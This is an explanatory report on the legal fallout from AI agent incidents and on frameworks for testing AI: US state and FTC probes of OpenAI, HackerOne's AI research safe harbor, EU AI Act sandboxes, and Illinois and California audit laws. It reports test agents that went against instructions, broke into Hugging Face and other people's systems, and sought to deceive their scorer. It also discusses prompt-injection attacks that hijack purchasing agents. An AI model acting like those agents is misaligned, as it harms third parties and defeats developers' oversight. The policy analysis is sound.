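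Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. The request also covers matters unrelated to testing, such as offering ChatGPT to children, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI to see whether its controls broke consumer protection law. A group of 15 states led by Iowa has asked the company for information about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

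The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. Infobae reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The inquiry also includes METR. As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

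The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting by themselves. If so, it would be easier to attribute their actions to the people who wrote the instructions. But his description doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well, because those agents went against OpenAI's instructions.

Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that he called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. OpenAI's answers do not appear to be public. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps.

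At the hearing, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers. This could spare victims from proving intent, but product liability generally applies to products a company has sold or supplied. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so Congress would have to extend the rules to cover models still in testing.

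## HackerOne's safe harbor for outside testers

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own agents when those agents reached other people's systems. An independent researcher who tests a company's agent without an invitation has a legal problem from the first prompt, because the agent belongs to someone else. HackerOne runs a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a payment called a bug bounty. In January 2026 it published a standard promise that companies can adopt to reduce the legal risk to researchers.

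### What an outside researcher risks

Suppose a researcher tests whether a misleading web page can make a firm's purchasing agent buy the wrong lamps. The most likely penalty is a banned account, which can end the study halfway. An automatic filter may not be able to distinguish a researcher's attempts from a fraudster's, and the firm can close an account without going to court. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, MIT AI researcher Shayne Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts in many cases, and that some may also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

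The firm could also sue for breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account normally accepts terms of service, which often forbid trying to bypass safeguards. A court might award little if the research caused no loss, but defending the case would still be expensive.

Breaking anti-hacking law is more serious because it can lead to prison. If a researcher with an ordinary customer account gets the agent to reveal another customer's orders, they may have gone beyond what the firm authorised, which could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

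Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. These works include software, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on an app to study the agent inside could face a claim even without copying anything.

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But AI researchers often study things other than security, such as whether an agent treats some customers worse than others or misreports what it bought. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne asked the department to clarify this, but the department does not appear to have done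 so. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it.

The Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records a request for another exemption to cover research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, including research unrelated to security or safety. Longpre was one of two people who spoke for the academics.

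The Office decided against an exemption later that year. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, one reason was that section 1201 does not apply to several common research techniques. A researcher who uses only those techniques therefore has a good argument against a threatened lawsuit under that section. Other techniques may still be risky, and the decision does not affect other anti-hacking laws. The Office does not appear to have changed its position since, and its next review should finish in 2027.

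### The 2024 proposal

In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed a remedy that did not require a new law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that they wanted AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect good-faith, public-interest research from lawsuits if the researcher followed accepted practice for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, would protect the researcher's account from suspension.

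Researchers need a company both to promise not to sue them and to leave their accounts open. Otherwise, the company could still stop a study by closing the account or sue when the results come out.

The policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Some policies have changed since then.

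HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 and lists the 2024 memo among the recommendations it follows (HackerOne, 2026). The company already had a Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary security research, introduced just over three years earlier (HackerOne, 2022).

HackerOne adopted the legal half of the proposal but left out most of the technical half. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* includes a limited exemption from the terms of service, which gives a researcher grounds to object to a ban. But the statement contains no promise to keep the researcher's account open, and an automatic filter may close it long before anyone reads the objection.

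### What an adopting company promises

A company that adopts the statement makes the promise in its own name. The promise covers "Good Faith AI Research", which means using an AI system to test, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must design the work to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of the system or its users.

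The words "unintended outcome" are the main improvement on HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. If a purchasing agent adds forty unwanted warranties to an order, that is an unintended outcome even if the agent has no security flaw.

The definition also fits agents less well when the research mostly protects people who don't use the agent, such as a study of whether the purchasing agent sends false orders to suppliers. A reasonable company would probably accept this as research into the safety of the system, but the researcher should ask first. HackerOne also says that some conduct may not qualify, such as withholding findings until somebody pays, taking sensitive data unnecessarily or copying the system to build a competing product.

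If the research qualifies, the company will not sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing the technical measures that protect the system. This should remove most of the risk of a section 1201 claim from that company. The company also waives conflicting terms of service for the research "on a limited basis". The AI statement does not define "limited", and the Gold Standard waives such terms without that qualification.

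If a third party takes legal action against the researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith, but only if the researcher asks and the company has the information. The company does not promise to pay for a lawyer or cover any damages, so HackerOne's press release makes the commitment sound more generous than it is when it describes it as supporting researchers against third-party claims. GitHub's bug bounty programme offers more useful protection. Before GitHub passes the substance of a report to an affected third party, it gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher.

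The AI statement applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", which could leave some researchers unprotected. A researcher who tests an agent for a month and finds nothing has no flaw to report, and one who loses access halfway may not have reported anything yet. The Gold Standard asks only for a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines while the programme is active. Researchers relying on the AI statement would be wise to send a short report even if they find nothing.

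HackerOne's guidance describes two further protections that are not in the statement. First, the company should not decide alone whether disputed conduct was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. Second, a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, reasoning that the protection never applied in that case.

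That exception could let a company dispute a researcher's protection by alleging bad faith, and HackerOne doesn't say who would settle the dispute. Researchers would be safer if companies adopting the safe harbor copied both protections into their own programme rules.

Adopting the safe harbor does not change a programme's scope. If a firm lists its purchasing agent's website as open to testing but not the agent's email account, the email account remains off limits.

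### Who has adopted it

HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. Adopters get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne does not appear to have published the number of adopters.

The developers of pwnkit, an automated hacking tool, have published an unofficial count of the programmes that make the older promise, the Gold Standard. Their *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to an ordinary researcher's account. The AI version is newer and optional, so its share is probably lower. The count needs some caution because the developers have not released the underlying data, and the page is dated 6 May but describes a change to HackerOne's rules on 11 May as if it had already happened.

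The same audit also checked whether programmes allow automated tools, which matters to researchers who use one agent to test another. pwnkit searched the programmes' policies for certain words and classed 131 as banning such tools and only two as clearly allowing them. Another 259 did not mention the subject, and pwnkit warns researchers not to treat that as consent. A researcher might therefore be allowed to try to trick the purchasing agent by hand but not to have another agent do it overnight.

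HackerOne's launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic's records on the platform don't show whether it adopted the AI safe harbor. The record for its former disclosure programme, which closed in May, listed the Gold Standard but left the AI safe harbor entry blank (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then directed all reports to its bug bounty, where the entries for both the Gold Standard and the AI safe harbor were blank on 7 May. These blanks don't mean that Anthropic refused either promise, and it may have adopted either since. On that date, however, researchers seem to have had only Anthropic's own safe harbor to rely on.

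### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the company not to take legal action over research that follows the policy in good faith. But Anthropic judges good faith in its "sole determination", which HackerOne advises companies against.

Anthropic also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This is awkward because accessing a computer may be legal only if its owner authorised it. HackerOne's statement calls good-faith research "authorized activity". Anthropic does not use those words, but it promises not to sue, and its invitation to look for vulnerabilities surely implies some permission.

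The larger gap is that the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, which means deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. The bug bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and other problems with a model's responses. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting these problems, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a form for jailbreaks that consistently extract information related to biological threats. However, inviting these reports doesn't clearly protect the testing needed to produce them.

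Anthropic's bug bounty covers some faults in agents. For example, Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt that Claude Code, its coding agent, shows the user before running a command. It is less clear whether the bounty covers a web page that tricks an agent into making a bad purchase. Exploiting the model's judgement is out of scope, but the result looks much like a security breach.

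OpenAI (2026) deals with that case directly in its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March and covers text that an attacker plants to hijack a user's agent. The bounty also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds.

OpenAI's announcement of the programme does not mention legal protection. In a July 2024 copy of its policy on Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, OpenAI promised safe harbor to researchers who followed its rules when studying model issues. Before starting, a researcher should check that the current rules make the same promise.

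A hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for OpenAI's new programme. This spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works on one customer in ten, which could still do a lot of damage. The threshold also gives researchers a reason to repeat an attack, and twenty attempts at a live shop could mean twenty false orders. OpenAI does require tests of outside tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software, to comply with any third party's terms of service.

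OpenAI also has a network of outside testers selected from applicants. They clearly have permission to test because OpenAI commissions their work. CyberScoop reports that some members may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. A company that chooses both the testers and their assignments can avoid unwelcome questions, which is why Longpre and others wanted protection for researchers whom companies had not chosen.

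### Whom the permission binds

Suppose the firm that sells the purchasing agent has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and put the agent in scope. The firm built the agent on another company's model. A researcher plants misleading text on a web page, and the agent orders the wrong lamps from a real shop and reveals another customer's delivery address.

| Who might act against the researcher | Does the safe harbor protect the researcher? | What else would help |
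|---|---|---|
| The adopting firm | Yes, if the work was in good faith, in scope and reported | Written confirmation before any doubtful test |
| The model's provider | No | The provider's own safe harbor, or consent that the firm has obtained |
| The shop | No | A test shop that the firm controls |
| The customer | No | Invented customers and test accounts |
| A prosecutor | Not directly, but the firm's permission weakens a charge over access to the agent | The Justice Department's policy, for federal charges over security research |

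The model's provider is easy to forget because the researcher may have no account with it. The agent sends its prompts through the firm's account. If the provider notices an attack, it may suspend that account, and the agent would stop working for every customer. The firm should get the provider's approval for the testing before inviting anyone to attack the agent.

The shop has little to complain about if somebody pays for the lamps and keeps them, but it loses money if the researcher cancels the order after the shop has packed it. If the agent gets into the shop's own systems, the shop is in much the same position as Hugging Face. The researcher can't use the firm's permission as a defence, because under HackerOne's statement the firm cannot authorise research on a third party's AI systems and the promise does not bind third parties.

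The customer never agreed to anything either. HackerOne suggests that a clear authorisation may help a company distinguish a researcher's access from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. The company could then avoid an unnecessary announcement, but the customer might never learn who saw the address. Anthropic's rules are a good model here. They require researchers to go no further than necessary to prove a flaw, keep no data and report any they see by accident.

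A prosecutor would find it hard to call the researcher's access to the agent unauthorised when the agent's owner had invited it in writing. The invitation doesn't protect the researcher from charges over the shop's systems. The 2022 policy might help there, since planting text to hijack an agent is close to ordinary security research, but a careless test may not count as good faith.

### Permission and the risk of damage

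Rob Enderle, principal analyst at the Enderle Group, expects much more from the framework. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, he said it would shield security service providers and their staff from much of the liability if something went wrong. He also said it would allow rigorous testing while "mitigating the risk that the AI agent being developed will go rogue".

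The point about liability holds only for legal claims by the company that adopted the safe harbor. A service firm hired by that company should already have that permission in its contract. The firm's larger worry is a claim by the shop or the customer, which the safe harbor doesn't prevent. A firm that took Enderle's advice at face value might neglect protections that would help, such as insurance or a contract in which the client agrees to pay for third-party claims.

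The claim about rogue agents is mistaken because authorising a test does not contain the agent. HackerOne's statement does not require a sandbox, restrict an agent's network access or give anyone the means to stop a run. A safe harbor would not have cut off the package service or the open connection through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached strangers.

Enderle has a limited point, because researchers can lose the protection if they don't design their work to avoid harm, which gives them a reason to be careful. But an outsider usually can't see the agent's full logs, change its network settings or freeze its payment card. Only the firm can do those things, and the statement doesn't require it to.

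Enderle also thinks service firms could sell a certificate for AI systems managed within the framework. The certificate would be useful if it described the tests and their results, but if it recorded only that the testers had permission, a buyer could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent was safe.

A better argument for the safe harbor is that clear permission gets flaws reported sooner. Suppose a flaw in the purchasing agent causes ten false orders a day. If a researcher who would otherwise have kept quiet reports it 30 days before anyone else notices, customers and shops avoid 300 false orders. If researchers needed 1,000 attempts on live shops to find the flaw, and 2% of those produced a false order, the testing would have caused 20 false orders to prevent 300.

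By these invented figures, permission is well worth having even without containment. But if the flaw also shows up in a test shop, researchers can prevent the 300 false orders without causing the 20.

In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague said that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%. If both figures cover the same two years, valid reports per programme rose by about 61% (3.22 ÷ 2 = 1.61).

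The safe harbor probably explains little of that increase. It was less than ten months old when Sprague gave the interview in November. Companies had also released many more AI products in those two years, and researchers had better tools for finding flaws. HackerOne could better measure the safe harbor's effect by tracking programmes before and after they adopted it and comparing them with similar programmes that did not.

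A firm that wants outside help can reduce the danger by giving researchers a separate copy of its agent, with invented customers and a test shop that the firm runs. Researchers can then repeat an attack as often as they need to, and the false orders reach only that shop. If researchers have to try an attack on a real shop, the firm can ask the shop's owner first, agree on the number of orders and pay for them.

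## Testing under a regulator in the European Union and US states

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, limits the action regulators can take against a company that tests its own system under their supervision, whereas HackerOne's safe harbor limits how a company can act against a researcher.

The EU AI Act provides two routes for testing under a regulator. In a regulatory sandbox, the provider and a public authority agree on a plan, and the authority supervises the work. In real-world testing outside a sandbox, the provider tries out a high-risk system on real people under a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary laboratory tests need neither, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to testing until the provider puts a system on the market or tests it in the real world.

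A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, whereas the sandboxes that AISI builds are computing environments. An agent in a regulatory sandbox could have full internet access if the plan allowed it.

### What a regulatory sandbox offers

Article 57 of the EU AI Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. A provider can use it to develop and test an innovative system for a limited time before release. The test plan must ensure appropriate safeguards and may include supervised tests in real-world conditions. The supervising authority advises on risks and legal requirements. It can suspend the test or end the provider's participation if a serious risk cannot be reduced.

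The main protection is that authorities will not fine a provider for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For a large company, fines over high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on complying with it.

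The sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", but the sentence on liability also covers existing providers. A company that already sells an earlier version of its agent should ask the authority to confirm in writing that it qualifies.

Providers remain liable for any damage their experiments do to third parties. If a purchasing agent in a sandbox sends a lamp shop forty false orders, the authority may not be able to fine the provider, but the shop can still sue. Article 57 does not give the shop a new claim, so the shop would have to rely on existing law, which often means proving that the provider was careless. The article also does not protect anyone from prosecution under national hacking laws.

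Suppose the plan requires staff to stop any run in which an agent attacks the systems around it. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw and staff stopped it promptly, the provider would have a good case for relief from fines. Letting the run continue, as OpenAI did in June 2026, would violate the plan.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence that the system complies with the Act. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account", but it doesn't guarantee approval. The public can read the exit report only if the provider and the authority both agree. Each authority must publish at least a summary of its annual report on the sandbox, and the annual reports must cover incidents. Testers elsewhere could then learn from failures that companies would prefer to keep private.

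### Real-world testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system before release without joining a sandbox. Its main conditions, with the rules on consent in Article 61, are as follows:

| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Systems | The system has a high-risk use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The 2026 amendments also opened this kind of testing to AI in some regulated products. |
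| Approval | The national market surveillance authority approves the test and a written plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as approval unless national law rules this out. |
| Time limit | Six months, with one extension of up to six more if the provider notifies the authority and explains why. |
| Consent | The people taking part give free and informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. There is a limited exception for law enforcement. |
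| Oversight | Qualified people with the necessary training and authority oversee the test, both at the provider and at any organisation using the system. |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. |
| Incidents | The provider reports serious incidents and immediately reduces the risk, or else suspends or ends the test. |

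The provider must normally register the test as well. *Annex 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the registration rules, lists a unique identification number for each test and the provider's contact details, both of which participants must receive. A person harmed by the test then knows whom to contact, unlike the student who argued with AISI's agent on GitHub.

In return, the provider can test a high-risk system before completing the assessment that the EU AI Act requires for release. According to the definitions attached to Article 60a of the Act, a real-world test does not count as putting a system on the market or into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or 60. A provider that skips a condition, such as obtaining consent, therefore risks having its test treated as an unlawful release.

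Unlike the sandbox, Article 60 provides no relief from fines, and the provider is liable for damage under both. A company that expects difficult legal questions therefore has a good reason to prefer the sandbox.

The new Article 60a allows member states to permit similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. It keeps the conditions on consent and oversight but omits the one on reversibility, presumably because actions such as a car's turn can't be undone.

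### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm wants to test an agent that ranks job applications for an employer and invites the best candidates to interviews. This test fits the Act well because recruitment is a listed high-risk use, the applicants are known, and the employer can assign a recruiter to oversee the agent.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the firm seeking consent to explain the purpose of the test, any inconvenience and how long it will last, among other things. But an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse, however clear the explanation. The employer could reduce the pressure by having recruiters assess everyone in the usual way and promising that the agent's ranking will not affect the result.

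That arrangement also makes the agent's decisions easy to disregard, but it would not show whether recruiters rely too heavily on the ranking once the ranking affects hiring. If the employer lets it affect hiring, the employer needs to review the agent's rejections while the job is still open, because changing a rejected applicant's record after somebody else has been hired would not effectively reverse the decision. The harness should also hold the agent's invitations and rejections until a recruiter approves them.

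Consent affects the statistics too. Suppose 70% of applicants agree to take part, and the agent wrongly rejects 5% of them. The error rate among the other 30% is unknown and could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Across all applicants, the rate could therefore be anywhere between:

0.7 × 5% = 3.5% and 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%

The true rate is probably much closer to 5%, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree. For example, applicants with gaps in their employment history may be more wary of automated screening, and the agent may be more likely to reject them by mistake. The firm can test for this with invented applications before it involves real applicants.

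A sandbox would be the better choice for this firm if it could get a place. The authority could advise on discrimination, and the data protection authority would have to be involved because the agent processes personal data. An applicant who suffered unlawful discrimination could still bring a claim.

### A general coding agent

A coding agent with a command line and internet access can do far more damage than the screening agent, but it is much less likely to count as high-risk. The Act classifies systems largely by their "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Writing software is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 60 doesn't apply to the agent unless the provider also offers it for a use that is listed.

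That approach works for a tool with one purpose. An agent's purpose can change from one request to the next, and sometimes during a single run. If an employer asks a coding agent to write and run a program that sorts job applications, the agent is screening applicants even though its provider never intended this. The employer may take on the provider's duties if it turns a general agent into a high-risk system, but this happens after the original provider's tests, so it doesn't make them subject to Article 60.

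Hacking tests also fit the Act's definition of real-world testing badly. Real-world testing examines a system "for its intended purpose" to check whether it complies with the Act. AISI wanted to know what its agents could do with their cyber classifiers switched off, which is closer to testing for misuse. OpenAI intended to run a laboratory test, so even under EU law it would have had no reason to seek approval for real-world testing before its agents reached Hugging Face.

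The rules on consent also assume that the tester knows whom the system will affect. The Act defines a "subject" as a natural person who participates in the test. Hugging Face is a company, so it can't be a subject. The maintainer whose project AISI's agent attacked was a person, but nobody could have known beforehand to ask for his consent.

Reversibility has the same limitation. An employer can disregard a ranking, but other people's computers may run a malicious package before the tester knows it exists. The approved plan must also describe the test's geographical scope. This is easy for a test on one employer's vacancies but hard for an agent on the open internet, which may reach a server in Texas that a German authority cannot authorise it to access.

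A regulatory sandbox is more flexible because Article 57 covers innovative AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones. A coding agent's provider could agree with the regulator on a plan that runs the agent in a technical sandbox with outbound access blocked, names someone to watch the runs and sets a deadline for notifying victims. The relief from fines would be worth less to this provider than to the recruitment firm, because fewer of the Act's duties apply to the agent.

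The Act also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, set up an EU-level sandbox, but doesn't require it to. The sandbox would cover systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could be the most useful sandbox for agents, because national authorities may have trouble hiring people who can judge whether such an agent is adequately isolated. The law firm CMS, in its summary of the original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expected the sandbox to operate from 2028.

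### New dates, and few places to apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. ACT, an industry group, explains in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028.

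The new testing provisions, which were not delayed in the same way, apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the recruitment firm will have only four months to apply, run its test and act on the exit report before its duties begin. Real-world testing is available sooner, but a firm that wanted to finish the full twelve months before the duties apply would have to start by the beginning of December 2026. The delay makes the relief from fines less valuable for now, since a provider can't be fined for breaching duties that do not yet apply.

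As of early December 2026, no operator of an EU sandbox appears to have said publicly that it accepts general-purpose agents. Spain selected twelve high-risk systems for an early pilot in 2025. In Germany, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot that simulated a sandbox, and also describes the regulator's part in a European pilot called EUSAiR. Being an agent does not disqualify a system. In the pre-Omnibus text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 58 opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the selection criteria. The Commission sets the common principles for those criteria.

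Even an open sandbox may not be worth joining. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank study of financial technology, according to which sandboxes can help regulators and companies, but paperwork and a shortage of resources could outweigh the benefits. For example, a provider that updates its agent every few weeks would gain little from a sandbox if the authority took three months to approve each change to the plan.

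### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois and California rely on outside auditors instead of having a regulator approve individual tests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't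 depend on the result. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. If it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

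Passing the audit does not protect a company from a victim's lawsuit, because the law leaves existing rights and remedies intact and its provisions on audits and penalties include no such defence. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but a published report that describes weak internal controls could help them prove carelessness under existing law.

The audit may still miss tests like those of July 2026. The framework has to cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But it is written for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company could comply fully and still leave a package service connected to the internet.

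The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is similarly narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The break-in at Hugging Face might fall into that category, since the agents looked for ways to deceive their scorer, but a company could plausibly argue otherwise.

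### California regulates the auditors first

California has no general requirement for AI audits. Several bills that included one failed or had the requirement removed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (July 2026). The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards. Business groups had told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent".

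Two laws signed on 9 September are meant to build that profession. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring an auditor is voluntary under both laws.

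Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The company can show the court its audit, but the court can still find the company liable. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

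The clause refers to an audit that someone has performed, whether or not the company passed. A victim could therefore point to an audit that found an open internet connection, especially if the company ignored the finding. Nobody can use the clause until the state identifies its standards. AB 1405 does not appear to add a defence of its own.

### Whether an audit should protect the company

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, in which certification by a private body was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. The signed law includes neither the defence nor the presumption.

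Supporters of the original bill, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than government agencies, and that the arrangement would encourage companies to meet them. The incentive matters most when victims rarely win compensation. Suppose a company's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and victims recover a quarter of their losses on average. The company expects to pay $1 million a year. An $800,000 audit that halved the risk would prevent $2 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the audit also gave the company a complete defence, it would save the full $1 million, and the company would buy it.

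After the audit, an engineer might find a $100,000 repair that would halve the remaining risk, preventing another $1 million of expected harm. A company that was still liable would save $250,000 and so would make the repair. A company with a complete defence would save nothing, so it would have no financial reason to make the repair, and its victims would recover nothing if the harm occurred.

The Senate committee made the same objection without the figures. Its example was a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. Under the original bill, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not have sued either the company or the developer for negligence. The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to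 become a certifier.

A presumption of due care would have been less harsh, but it could still be hard to overcome when the company holds the evidence. Hugging Face could not have used its own logs to show what OpenAI's staff knew in June. Under a presumption, a victim would at least need early access to the agent's records and the full audit report.

The case for rewarding audits with a legal defence is weakest where the law can require audits, as it does in Illinois. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. SB 813 ended up close to that position, which seems right because it gives a careful company some benefit from its audit without making victims bear the losses from the auditor's mistakes.

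The weight an audit deserves depends on what the auditor examined and when. A report on the sandbox used for the run, with a test of its network connections just beforehand, would be much better evidence of care than an approval of the company's written framework months earlier.
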